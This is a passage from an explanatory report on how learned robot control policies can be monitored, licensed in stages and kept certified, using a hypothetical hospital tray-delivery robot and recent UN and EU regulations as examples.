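The last row is encouraging, but it covers only five runs, and the labels seem to come from replaying the real robot's states in the simulator. If so, the row measures how well the monitor predicts simulated stops. The monitor also missed about one unsafe state in 17 and wrongly flagged three safe states in ten. When Sun and colleagues simulated a floor with more friction, the monitor recognised 75 per cent of unsafe states, down from 89 per cent, because the robot's feet could no longer slip slightly as it braked. The sudden stop tipped the robot over the edges of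 its feet, a kind of fall the network hadn't learned.

Sun and colleagues claim too much when they argue that recognising over 99 per cent of unsafe states satisfies the risk reduction that safety integrity level 2 requires. The figure comes from simulation, at a setting that also flagged 38 per cent of safe states as unsafe. IEC 61508 lets a level 2 function fail up to one in 100 times it is needed, but only if it is needed no more than once a year. A function that works continuously must have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours to meet level 2.

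The study is more useful for showing when stopping is dangerous. Most of the unsafe states occurred while the robot was picking up or putting down the object. Its legs stood still, but its arms hit something on their way to the set position because the fallback controller has no information about the surroundings. The monitor must therefore act before the robot gets into such a state, since a later alarm would trigger a stop that the monitor predicts will fail.

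### Choosing among several actions

A safety filter can also do damage, because the command closest to the policy's choice may be a poor one. *Certify, Then Select* (Moroncelli and Roveda, 2026) proposes an alternative for diffusion policies, which turn random numbers into short sequences of movements. Different random numbers give different sequences for the same scene, so the policy can produce several options without retraining.

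The CAST method usually draws eight action sequences. A program predicts where each would take the robot and rejects any that would break a given constraint, such as staying out of a zone. A separate network, the critic, picks the remaining sequence that seems most likely to complete the task. If the program rejects all eight, the robot uses a fallback.

Moroncelli and Roveda prove that a certified sequence satisfies the constraint however bad the critic is, provided the errors in predicting the robot and the obstacle stay within set margins. They use conformal prediction to set the obstacle's margin. They find the largest forecast error in each recorded episode, then choose a margin that covers it in, say, 95 per cent of episodes. The chance of breaking the constraint at any time in a new episode is then at most 5 per cent plus the chance that the error in predicting the robot's own position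 exceeds its margin, which they don't calibrate. The bound applies only if every sequence the robot carries out has passed the check.

A simulation study compared CAST with a safety filter. A run counted as a success only if the robot completed its task and satisfied the constraint throughout.

| Test | Safety filter | CAST | CAST with look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, route blocked | 72% | 81% | 99% |
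| Quadrotor, no-fly zone | 44% | 68% | 93% |
| Humanoid, limit on effort | 26% | 78% | 87% |

The filter never let the quadrotor enter the no-fly zone, but the quadrotor crashed in 56 per cent of runs because the corrections to its thrust disrupted the rest of the flight. On the humanoid, the filter weakened the motor commands to keep within the limit, and the robot fell in 74 per cent of runs. The look-ahead version also checks whether the policy is likely to have certified options for the next several decisions, which stops the robot from choosing a safe movement that later leaves it with none.

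In another test, a pedestrian crossed the robot's path. Moroncelli and Roveda had the robot fall back on braking that the program had already certified, rather than on a filter's correction. With CAST, successful runs rose from 60 to 81 per cent. Across the controllers they tested this way, no contact occurred during a certified movement or certified braking. All 50 contacts occurred after the robot had stopped, when the pedestrian walked into it. Such contacts could still cause harm, for example if a frail patient fell over a stationary robot in a dim corridor.

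The proof also assumes that the robot doesn't affect how the obstacle moves. But patients step aside, hesitate or reach for the tray, so the ward robot's manufacturer would have to record patients near a moving robot and recalibrate the margins whenever the robot's behaviour changed.

### The wrong medicine and the needless stop

A distance rule can't detect that a tray holds the wrong medicine. The robot could drive at a safe speed, stop at the right distance and gently hand over a fatal dose. The danger comes from what the object is, but a barrier function contains only positions and speeds. It also can't determine whether a request is acceptable or whether the sensor data is valid.

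The wristband check covers one hazard of this kind, a tray that goes to the wrong patient. Others need a learned monitor. *OGAM* (2026) describes one that reduces a spoken command to a short form, such as "move the wine to the wine rack", then measures how much weight the policy's network gives to those objects in the camera image. If the pattern differs from that of successful runs for long enough, the monitor stops the robot. It could catch a robot reaching for the wrong tray, but not a pharmacist's mistake in filling the right one, which the hospital has to prevent before the robot arrives.

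Another monitor, Sentinel, checks whether the policy's planned movements stay consistent from moment to moment, and uses a vision-language model to check whether the task is progressing. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that Sentinel detected over 97 per cent of failures in simulated and real tasks, without having had examples of them. That is a good result for finding stuck or erratic robots, but missing up to 3 per cent of failures is far from missing one in 10,000.

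More monitors also mean more false alarms. If the ward robot passes 20 patients an hour and stops needlessly for 5 per cent of them, it will stop once an hour, perhaps in a doorway. Nurses who have to keep restarting it may look for a way to switch the monitor off.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated how many false alarms are worth tolerating. They assumed that stopping and resetting the robot takes ten times as much effort as a typical successful run. Even a monitor that detected every failure at the start would save effort only if it interrupted fewer than about 2 to 3 per cent of successful runs. A simple monitor that checked for lack of progress interrupted about 7 per cent, and its alarms often came too late to save much time.

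All the failures in that study were runs that timed out, and nobody could get hurt. If a stop might prevent a broken hip, a hospital should accept many more false alarms. But the study also supports a milder response than stopping. When the robot reacted to an alarm by pausing, letting go and pulling back its arm before carrying on, the penalty for acting on alarms rather than ignoring them fell by a factor of 3 to 13, although acting on them still wasn't clearly better. The ward robot could similarly slow down or pull in its arm when a learned monitor raises an alarm, and keep the full stop for the scanner.

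### Robots without a trusted fallback

Simplex depends on a fallback that engineers trust. The ward robot can use its brakes. A humanoid can fall if it simply shuts down, so its fallback is another complicated controller, which may be no easier to certify than the policy it replaces.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, offer a partial answer by showing that checks during operation can replace proving in advance that the fallback controller is safe. The fallback controller proposes a complete plan for getting to safety from the robot's next position, and a program checks it. If the plan fails the check, the robot follows the last one that passed. In one case study, this prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft whose neural network controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands.

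The check has to predict what the robot will do, which is much easier for an aircraft in open air than for a foot landing on a wet floor. The friction result for the G1 shows how quickly such predictions can go wrong. Sun and colleagues suggest improving the fallback using the states where stopping fails, and adding a recovery controller that first brings the robot back to a state it can stop from. Both ideas could make stops safer, but each adds another controller that needs evidence, so a wheeled robot makes more sense for carrying trays on a ward.

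## Can a robot earn its certificate in stages and keep it in use?

Tests, proofs and monitors do not cover all of the ward robot's behaviour when it first goes to work. Hospitals have a similar problem with new staff, because nobody can check in advance how a nurse will handle every situation. Examiners test nurses on a sample of situations, senior staff supervise their first months, and the licensing authority can withdraw their licence. Several groups have proposed licensing robots in much the same way.

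### What a driving test assumes

A driving examiner sees only a small sample of what a candidate will meet on the road. If a candidate handles 40 independent situations without a serious error, the examiner can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the candidate would fail in fewer than 7.2 per cent of such situations. Nobody would license a driver on that figure alone. Examiners can accept so short a test because they already know a lot about people, such as that someone who stops for a child in a red coat will also stop for one in a blue coat. EE Times' *When Your Teenage Robot Can Drive* (2019) points out that society also expects human drivers to be mature enough to anticipate what might happen next.

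A robot could pass the same test without these abilities. For example, Tesla's software has confused the moon with a traffic light, and examiners don't check whether a person can tell them apart.

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, has studied how regulators could adapt human licensing examinations to autonomous systems. In the Navy, engineers clear an aircraft on the assumption that a qualified pilot will fly it. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* describes qualifying the pilot as largely a matter of trust, because a commanding officer has to judge how the pilot will make decisions in abnormal conditions. When there is no pilot on board, someone has to find evidence of how the machine will make those decisions.

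Many places also give young drivers a graduated licence, which lifts restrictions as they gain experience. *Should Autonomous Cars Have to Pass a Driver's Exam?* reports that Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle of the University of Michigan considered whether this would make sense for self-driving cars and reached a mixed answer. A frozen policy doesn't improve with practice as a teenager does, because its weights stay the same. Restricting the robot to easy conditions still limits the harm it can do while engineers collect data.

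Robots have one advantage over human candidates because every copy of a policy is the same, so one examination can cover a whole fleet. That examination can therefore last for months, whereas no hospital could examine each nurse for 2,500 hours.

A short examination could at least reject bad robots. Henry Liu has proposed a basic driver's test for autonomous vehicles, arguing that a company ready to deploy them on a large scale should pass it easily (Transport Topics' *Expert Proposes Driver's Test for Autonomous Vehicles*). Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues suggest in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* (2026) that familiar routines like driving exams may build trust better than technical checklists. Greater trust would help patients only if the exam predicted how the robot behaves on the ward. Otherwise, they would trust the robot more than they should.

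### Evidence-based licensure

*A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) sets out a detailed licensing scheme for autonomous systems, including ones that keep learning. It comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the US Department of Defense. Under the scheme, an authority would license a system for particular missions, in particular surroundings and operated in a particular way. The licence would rest on a set of "dependability cases", which are like safety cases but also cover matters such as security and whether the system does its job.

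A driver's licence combines several kinds of evidence, including age, a training course, a road test and past record. Tate and colleagues would similarly certify a robot by combining proofs, test results, earlier certification of related claims and experience in similar conditions. They require enough assurance for the robot's particular use, not proof beyond all doubt.

The licence then widens in steps. In their example, a reconnaissance drone plans its own route but copes badly with wind, which makes it more likely to hit trees and buildings. The authority might first license it for light winds over flat ground. It would then allow either stronger winds or obstacles, but not both, and general use only after that. A licence can also cover a person and a machine together. The ward robot might first get a licence for deliveries in which a nurse steers it remotely.

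Tate and colleagues judge behaviour with normative oracles, which are models of what the system ought to do. An oracle has three parts, which they compare to an "answer key", a "grader" and a "score". For a tray delivery, the answer key might require that the right patient gets the tray within ten minutes and that the arm touches nobody. The grader could be a program that checks the robot's log and a ceiling camera's video against those rules. The score could include a pass or fail and how close the arm came to the patient.

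An oracle can check an outcome even if nobody has specified the best action in advance. For instance, it is easy to recognise that a vehicle got stuck on rough ground, even though choosing a path over that ground is hard. This makes oracles suitable for learned policies, whose individual decisions engineers can't check against written steps.

Developers sometimes build an oracle into the system as a monitor, and testers then need another oracle to judge the monitor. On the Boeing 787, developers added a check for misaligned packets of transponder data to the routine that handled them. They set no standard for the routine and didn't monitor it during testing, so they didn't know how often misaligned packets occurred or how long the system took to recover.

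Oracles don't close the semantic gap. Tate and colleagues acknowledge that developers rarely write requirements complete and unambiguous enough for a program to turn into oracles, so they allow human experts, such as a nurse watching a video, to act as oracles instead.

Tate and colleagues explain in a companion volume that a system that keeps learning is unlikely to perform as it did when first certified, so it needs continuous certification. Under this scheme, the authority could retest it at intervals, or whenever monitoring shows its decisions moving away from the oracles. If the new tests support only a narrower licence, the operator may be able to restore the version the authority originally licensed.

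### Borrowing from drug trials

A developer of autonomous shuttles, writing for the World Economic Forum (2018), proposed testing self-driving vehicles the way companies test new medicines. Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues make a similar comparison in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022). One of them, David Danks, had already co-written a policy proposal for cars, *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles* (London and Danks, 2018).

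In dynamic certification, a certificate lists permitted combinations of use and context, such as carrying trays in a surgical ward by day. Regulators add or remove combinations as they learn more. The American drug regulator, the FDA, similarly approves a drug for limited uses under close oversight and gradually widens the approval. Bakirtzis and colleagues don't think regulators can apply the FDA's drug procedures directly to software, but they cite them as proof that a staged system can work.

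One proposal divides testing into three stages. Early-phase testing happens in a laboratory or another controlled setting, where developers also build a model of the system and its surroundings. In transitional testing, the system works in the real world under heavy supervision, and testers put it in difficult situations to find its limits. In confirmatory testing, it works under the conditions of its certificate, while developers watch for failures and for cases where the system does what the developers intended but not what users want. A system can also move back a stage.

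A simple model shows how evidence can change the permitted contexts. A delivery drone must land on the spot whenever it loses its radio connection, and it might land on a robot on the ground. The designers don't yet know the probability of losing the connection or of regaining it. If they assume the two are equal, they can show that the drone completes its mission without an incident at least 93 per cent of the time. If later tests show that the probabilities differ, the designers must revisit the model.

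They might then require that the chance of losing the connection be at most 15 per cent. A suburb could meet this limit while a city with concrete buildings didn't. The designers could fit a better radio, ask for more signal towers or let the drone land only on roofs. Landing only on roofs lets the drone avoid the robot whatever the two probabilities are, but the drone may have to wait a long time. The example uses a small grid, so it illustrates the procedure but provides little evidence about real drones.

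The comparison with medicines partly fails for the ward robot, because a drug stays the same from the first trial to the last, but a policy that the manufacturer retrains every month would be a different product at each stage. The manufacturer would have to either freeze the policy during each stage or show how much of the earlier evidence still applies.

### Three stages for the ward robot

Bakirtzis and colleagues set no numerical thresholds, so the ones below are invented.

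| Stage | What the licence permits | What opens the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Early-phase | Simulation, and a mock ward with actors and dummies | Assessed scanner and brakes, a proved wristband program, and 6,000 staged grabs without a dangerous response |
| Transitional | One ward, by day, at half a metre per second, with patients who have agreed and an attendant who can stop the robot | 10,000 deliveries without a dangerous failure, and an explanation for every intervention |
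| Confirmatory | Similar wards by day without an attendant, starting with 100 robots | For each extension, such as night work, a new supervised trial |

The middle stage lasts no longer than the trial behind the video log, so its evidence is weak on its own. The case for removing the attendant therefore depends heavily on the low speed, the scanner and the staged grabs. In the confirmatory stage, 100 robots would need about 3.4 years to run the 3 million clean hours the target requires.

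Supervision also hides what the robot would have done if the attendant had not pressed the button. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, suggest reporting a range for the failure rate. Suppose 12 of 500 runs end in an intervention and the rest go well. Without the interventions, between 0 and 2.4 per cent of the runs would have ended badly. If testers count all 12 as failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure probability is about 3.9 per cent. If they count all 12 as successes, as a manufacturer has reason to prefer, it is 0.6 per cent.

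Results from one stage may not hold in the next. In an invented example by Yang and colleagues, a robot's success rate falls from 94 to 91, 89 and finally 82 per cent as the robot moves towards use in a fleet. The last figure is an average over three sites with rates of 88, 86 and 72 per cent. A regulator who saw only the average would miss the serious problem at one hospital.

### Robots that check their own limits

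After a robot is certified, someone has to notice when the conditions its certificate depends on no longer hold. In *Train robots to self-certify their safe operation*, Robu, Flynn and Lane (2018) wanted robots to do part of this themselves. They were concerned with robots that inspect oil and gas equipment or maintain nuclear reactors in places people can't easily reach. A robot that learns a flawed model of its surroundings could damage the equipment it is meant to repair, so it should collect data as it works and compare them with its mission plan, with little help from its operators.

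The term "self-certification" is misleading here because it usually refers to a manufacturer declaring its own product compliant. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (2018), Fisher, Collins, Robu, Flynn and colleagues use it more narrowly, for a robot that checks whether it is still within the bounds under which someone else certified it. They don't expect the robot to certify itself again after it leaves those bounds.

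Their architecture gives the robot a self model, which describes its parts and how each should behave, and a safety model, which contains the limits and assumptions from the robot's certification. Two other models cover its tasks and its interactions with people. A decision-making program uses all four models.

Suppose a drone's certificate requires it to report its status at least once a second, and its antenna breaks. The drone records the fault in its self model. A monitor based on the safety model detects that the drone can no longer send reports and alerts the decision-making program. If the antenna can still send but not receive, the drone may be able to continue. Otherwise it looks for another way to communicate and makes an emergency landing if it finds none.

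This works best for parts whose correct behaviour engineers can describe. A sensor that sends 10 readings a second instead of 20 is easy to catch, but one that sends wrong readings at the right speed is harder. Faults in the ward robot's policy are harder still to catch, because no self model can contain a complete description of how the robot should treat patients. Engineers also have to write the monitors by hand. Fisher and colleagues expect that extracting them automatically from a long safety case would be extremely complex.

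The response should depend on how the robot leaves its operating domain. *ARC-2* (2026) separates a sudden exit, which needs an immediate physical response, from gradual drift, which calls for recertification or a smaller domain. The ward robot must stop if it rolls through an open door into a stairwell lobby. If the ward fills with more equipment over a year, someone should repeat the trial, but stopping the robot in the corridor would achieve nothing.

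### Indicators tied to the safety case

A safety performance indicator is a measurement attached to a claim in a safety case. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) explains that engineers use indicators to assess whether the assumptions behind a claim hold. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) treats them as the moving part of a safety case, linked to a fixed part that contains the arguments and the design. An indicator can cover the latest mission or the system's whole life. For the ward robot, some indicators might be:

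| Claim | Indicator | When to reopen the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The base stops before it hits anyone | Deceleration in each full stop | Any value below 1 m/s² |
| The arm keeps clear of patients who aren't reaching | Approaches within 10 cm, from a sample of videos | A higher rate than in the trial |
| The robot releases a tray only after a wristband match | Trays released without a logged match | Any at all |
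| The robot detects that it has left its domain | Exits that staff noticed and the robot didn't | Any at all |

Indicators such as close approaches to patients can reveal a change long before anyone is hurt. A hundred robots run about 73,000 hours a month. If their rate of dangerous failures rose to ten times the target, the fleet would still have a 48 per cent chance of going a month without one. If a robot's arm comes too close to a patient once in 100 hours, the same fleet produces about 730 such events a month, and an increase of a fifth would be clearly larger than chance variation. The weakness of this method is its assumption that close approaches and injuries rise together.

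Live data are most useful when they replace a figure that engineers once treated as fixed. In a calculation by Yang and colleagues, a robot must stay at least 1.90 metres from the nearest person. Its braking deceleration then falls from 2 to 1.2 metres per second squared, its reactions slow by 60 milliseconds and its position measurements become less certain. These changes raise the minimum safe distance to 2.86 metres. A robot 2 metres from a person would still meet the original limit but would be 0.86 metres too close.

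Performance can also fall when the robot stays the same but its working conditions change. Yang and colleagues describe a fleet that succeeds in 98 per cent of runs in the easiest conditions and 86 per cent in the hardest. When the share of work done in the hardest conditions grows from 5 to 20 per cent, mostly replacing work in the easiest, overall success drops from 96.2 to about 94.3 per cent. A hospital could cause such a shift by moving its medicine round to the evening.

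Keeping a safety case up to date with all this would take a lot of clerical work. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes software to help. Each claim would carry labels that link it to a monitor and give the estimated cost of renewing its evidence. If a monitor detected a broken assumption, or confidence in a claim fell below a set level such as 0.95, the software would reopen the claim. After an update, engineers would sort claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and renew the evidence for the last two groups in order of cost and importance to safety.

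They have built only the part that works before the robot goes into use. Their example is a wheeled robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store, slows down when radiation passes one threshold and halts when it passes a higher one. When an engineer saves a changed list of properties, a program reruns the model checker PRISM and rewrites the matching part of the safety case. They leave links to live monitors, the handling of updates and any extension to learned components to future work, so the ward robot's policy cannot yet have continuous assurance.

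### An independent record of the fleet

A manufacturer whose licence depends on a low count of close approaches has a reason to undercount them. *Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* (preprint, August 2026) therefore specifies an Independent Conformance Monitor, a component that records how robots in industrial plants behave. The paper sets 11 requirements, each with a check that a third party can carry out, and traces each one to a legal duty or a physical limit.

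The preprint also derives three limits on what such a monitor can do. The monitor responds too slowly to be part of any reaction loop, so it can supply evidence but can't stop a robot in time to protect someone.

A sensor's calibration determines the smallest deviation it can detect, and averaging more measurements doesn't help. If a ceiling camera measures the ward robot as 5 centimetres farther from every bed than it is, a million measurements will all contain the same error.

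A reference value measured during start-up can also disable a check without anyone noticing. Suppose a monitor sets its normal stopping distance from the first few stops of the day, when the brakes are cold and slow. It would then accept worn brakes as normal, and the record would show no fault.

The preprint includes no empirical validation. Its requirements are useful as a list of things to test, but nobody has shown that a monitor that meets them would catch a misbehaving fleet.

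### What an update does to old evidence

Yang and colleagues recommend a "living hazard log", in which every intolerable hazard has its own row and engineers keep the rows current. One row for the ward robot might contain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | The arm catches a drip tube while setting down a tray |
| Person and assumptions | A patient; serious injury possible; 80 trays a day near drips |
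| Prevention | The arm moves slowly beside beds |
| Detection and safe response | A wrist sensor feels a pull; the arm relaxes and the robot calls a nurse |
| Test and evidence | 500 deliveries past dummies with drips |
| Owner | A named engineer |
| Revalidation triggers | A new policy, camera, gripper or type of drip stand |

The last field prevents old evidence from staying in the safety case by default. When a trigger occurs, the hazard is open again until its owner either replaces the evidence or shows that it still applies.

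**A new policy.** Retraining means rechecking the drip-tube row, because slow, careful movement depends on the policy. The evidence for the scanner, the brakes and the wristband program mostly still holds. Yang and colleagues suggest tracking the share of intolerable hazards that have a barrier independent of the policy. If the ward robot has such barriers for six hazards out of ten, each monthly update means rechecking the other four. A better average score isn't enough, because it can hide new failures in cases that the previous version handled correctly, as *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) warns. The paper recommends keeping a set of old test cases and running every new version through them.

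**A new camera or gripper.** Yang and colleagues imagine a camera firmware update that leaves task success at 96 per cent but slows the robot's control cycles. The slowest 1 per cent took 72 milliseconds or more before the update and take at least 128 after it, which misses the 100-millisecond deadline. Anyone who checked only completed deliveries would approve the update. Yang and colleagues would restrict the robot's movement, halt the rollout and restore the last approved combination of firmware, policy and calibration. Restoring software doesn't always work, because the old policy may no longer behave as it did in its tests if technicians have fitted a different gripper.

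Changes in the hospital can invalidate the certification evidence even if no one alters the robot. In another example by Yang and colleagues, the wireless signal weakens as people add devices, a cleaning contractor switches to a product that affects the floor's grip, and an update to the lift changes how long it waits for the robot's reply. The lift company could announce its update in advance. The other two changes can be detected only by measuring the signal and the floor's grip regularly, so the log should record who does that and how often.

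*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends analysing each change to a robot that could affect safety. Targeted tests may be enough for minor changes, while a new body, more physical power or new core behaviour may require a new evaluation of the whole system. *Physical AI* adds that reports of incidents and near misses should be used to update the original hazard analysis.

For software, Yang and colleagues recommend releasing updates gradually. The new version first runs in "shadow" mode, computing commands that the robot doesn't carry out. It then controls a few robots in a "canary" release, and engineers compare it with the old version in every type of situation. They extend or withdraw the release according to thresholds they set beforehand. Shadow mode is safe, but if the new version would have turned left where the robot turned right, the rest of the recording doesn't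 show what the new version would have encountered.

### Learning at the patients' expense

All these schemes gather some of their evidence from real use, so they expose patients to a risk that nobody has yet measured. People in drug trials agree to take part, but when one patient on a ward agrees to robot deliveries, the patient in the next bed and a visiting grandchild might not have agreed. Confused patients often can't give valid consent, but if the trial leaves them out, the manufacturer learns nothing about the people most likely to grab the robot's arm. The robot's cameras also record everyone on the ward, which raises a separate question about consent to data collection.

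Only real use can supply 3 million representative hours, so a regulator that required them as proof before any use could never approve the robot. Delay would also lead to more medication errors if the robot would make fewer than tired staff do, but a manufacturer can't assume this benefit before the trial has measured it.

The stronger argument for staged licensing is that it limits the harm a bad version can do. Suppose an update causes 100 dangerous failures per million hours, a hundred times the target, and the operator needs a week after the first failure to stop the fleet. A thousand robots would cause about 17 more failures in that week, while ten robots would probably cause none, since the expected number is 0.17.

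But a small fleet also takes longer to reveal the fault. Ten robots running for a week would have only about a 15 per cent chance of a dangerous failure, so this bad update would usually pass a one-week canary release. The ten robots would have to run for about four months to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one failure. A manufacturer that retrains every month would have to retrain less often, or show that close approaches and other indicators would expose such a fault sooner. Until it can show that, a hospital has good reason to refuse monthly updates to the policy and accept only urgent repairs between full trials.

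## Which kinds of evidence do regulators accept?

Regulators decide what evidence a manufacturer needs before it can sell a robot. Road vehicle regulators have moved furthest beyond hazard lists and component ratings. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that sets international vehicle rules approved two regulations on automated driving systems, which do all the driving while they are switched on. The regulations have the same technical requirements but different legal effects.

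UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement with 62 members. Once one member's authority approves a vehicle under the regulation, the manufacturer can sell it without further checks in the other countries that apply the regulation. The United States, Canada and China aren't members. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, they voted to add the same requirements to a 1998 agreement, which doesn't provide for mutual recognition. That version is Global Technical Regulation No. 26.

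Regulation No. 185 will enter into force on about 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of members (at least 13 of the 62) object, according to a formal notice from the United Nations (2026). Members have six months from 30 July 2026 to do so. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the new rules were expected to take effect in about a month, while an official quoted by CTV News expected January 2027.

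The global version has no such date. Twelve parties voted for it and three abstained, and the forum entered it in its registry the same day, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), part of a website that collects the forum's papers. The global version binds manufacturers only where a country writes it into national law. Each member should start that process but can decline if it gives its reasons in writing, according to *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety agency.

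Countries are likely to use this freedom differently. Transport Canada's *United Nations Global Technical Regulation automated driving systems* commits Canada to national rules that include all or part of the text. China has based its own regulation on the draft and added more detailed provisions. The United States almost certainly won't copy the text into its regulations, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley.

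### What a carmaker has to show

Sidley describes the main requirements as they stood in the January 2026 draft, which experts amended in places before the vote. Most of them correspond to a kind of evidence from the earlier sections:

| Requirement | What the manufacturer provides | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Procedures that cover the system's whole life, with internal and outside audits | Process |
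| Safety case | An argument that no unreasonable risk remains in the stated operating domain | Process and behaviour |
| Credible test environments | Track, road and simulated tests, with reasons to trust the simulator | Behaviour |
| In-service monitoring | Investigations and reports of dangerous events after sale | Behaviour |
| Data recording | A tamper-resistant record that authorities can retrieve and read | Behaviour |

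Manufacturers still have to look for hazards as part of the safety case. The rules set no numerical limit on crashes. Carmakers don't have to drive the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation, and doing so wouldn't entitle them to approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese official who helped lead the drafting told the forum that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks.

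Authorities can check a manufacturer's claims with tests of their own. GlobalAutoRegs summarises proposals from spring 2026 for guidance on these tests. An assessor would choose test scenarios after studying the system's design and the claims in its safety case. The scenarios could lie inside the operating domain, at its edge or outside it, and the assessor could run some of them in simulation. If a car collided with something during testing, the manufacturer would have to find the root cause. If the driving system had contributed, the manufacturer would also have to show before approval that it had dealt with the problem.

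The proposals are less demanding about statistics. One covers tests of how the car responds, for example by pulling over, when it can't continue normally. The European Commission's revised wording encourages manufacturers to justify their number of scenarios, but no longer mentions statistical methods for choosing a sample size. A manufacturer could therefore offer ten successful runs and an explanation, although ten successful runs are compatible with a failure probability of up to 26 per cent. Another proposal does encourage manufacturers to calculate how many people should take part in tests. Statistical evidence is welcome under this approach, but a manufacturer can often win approval with little of it if the assessor accepts the rest of the argument.

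### Measuring a careful driver

The draft requires the system to drive "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". This standard was one of the options in the UK Law Commission's consultation. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would leave each manufacturer to explain how it applies the standard. The manufacturer could compare the car with a reference driver, describe the behaviour expected of a careful driver, or combine the two. The proposal doesn't favour either approach.

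The choice can change the result. Suppose a manufacturer's reference driver reacts in 0.75 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. At 14 metres per second, or about 50 kilometres per hour, this driver needs

14 × 0.75 + 14² / (2 × 7) = 24.5 metres

to stop. If a child runs out from between parked cars 30 metres ahead, the automated car must stop in time too. If the child appears 20 metres ahead, the reference driver would hit them at about 8 metres per second, so a car that did the same would meet the standard.

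A manufacturer that used careful behaviour as its standard could argue that a careful driver slows down beside parked cars, where children may be hidden. At 10 metres per second, the car would stop in less than 15 metres with the same reactions and brakes. A car could therefore pass the comparison with the reference driver but fail a test of careful behaviour because it was driving too fast before the child appeared.

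The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, told NHTSA that the standard defines neither the human baseline nor a way to show that a car matches it. It also objected to the requirement that the car's driving "shall not cause collisions", because no driving system can avoid every collision. It would prefer a requirement that forbids unreasonable risk.

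The alliance found other requirements both too detailed and too vague. The rules on simulation even cover the qualifications of individual staff, but there is no benchmark for "sufficient" validation, so a manufacturer can't tell when it has tested enough. The alliance still supported the global regulation, and some of its complaints serve its members' interests, such as its wish to narrow the duty to report injuries, which it thought might cover someone who gets a bandage from a pharmacy. But it is right that without a benchmark, competent assessors may disagree about whether the same tests were enough.

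Even the definitions are not settled. In May 2026, an expert from Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of other road users. The draft already listed animal behaviours that a car might encounter, but some experts asked whether the new definition would require cars to respond to insects. The experts postponed the decision. This is another example of the semantic gap, because human drivers brake for a dog but not for a wasp without needing a definition.

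### What the rules leave open about learned driving

The UN group began a second phase of work soon after the vote. Several of its October 2026 working papers, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, concern learned systems or evidence about them.

Japan raised concerns about end-to-end driving, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to choosing movements. The ward robot's policy works in much the same way. Japan pointed out that investigators may be unable to see how such a model reached a decision, reproduce its behaviour or find the root cause of an accident. This could make it hard to explain collisions during testing, as the proposed guidance would require. Japan suggested that the group identify the problems, discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and then amend the rules.

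The Netherlands proposed an AI management system that would cover data, training, testing, changes and monitoring. It listed as one advantage that manufacturers wouldn't need new approval whenever they updated a model. This would suit a company that retrains its policy every month, but regulators would be relying on process evidence for those updates, where that evidence is weakest.

A European Commission paper examined indicators of danger using recorded driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, which means that, given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, it would rate the crash as more dangerous about 88 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. The time left before a collision at the current speeds scored 0.832.

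These results support using close approaches as warnings, but they don't show that crashes rise in proportion with them. A hospital would need separate data on how often a robot arm's close approaches end in injury.

Britain and its vehicle approval agency considered whether authorities could approve a driving system separately from the car. A supplier could then have its system audited once and sell it for several types of vehicle. However, the supplier might withhold information from the carmaker, and it could be unclear which company was legally responsible for a failure. A robot manufacturer that builds its policy on another company's model would face the same problems.

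Britain also found that Regulation No. 185 contains some requirements without instructions for assessing them, and some assessment instructions that match no requirement. Authorities can probably correct these faults as they gain experience. For now, the FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* reasonably treats the rules as a beginning and not as definitive validation of the technology.

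### A learned part in a European machine

The UN regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, so it doesn't apply to the ward robot. In the EU, that robot would come under the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers will still assess most machines themselves. Only six high-risk categories require assessment by an outside body, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025).

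A summary from the European Parliament lists the six categories of product that an outside body must assess. Four are mechanical, such as vehicle lifts and certain guards. The other two involve "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". One covers safety components that companies sell separately. The other covers machines with such systems built in, and the outside body has to assess only the system, not the whole machine.

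The words "ensuring safety functions" matter a great deal for the ward robot:

| Part | Learned? | Has a safety function? | In a machine-learning category? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner and brakes | No | Yes | No |
| Policy that carries and hands over trays | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| Monitor that predicts contact with a drip stand | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a trained network counts as self-evolving |

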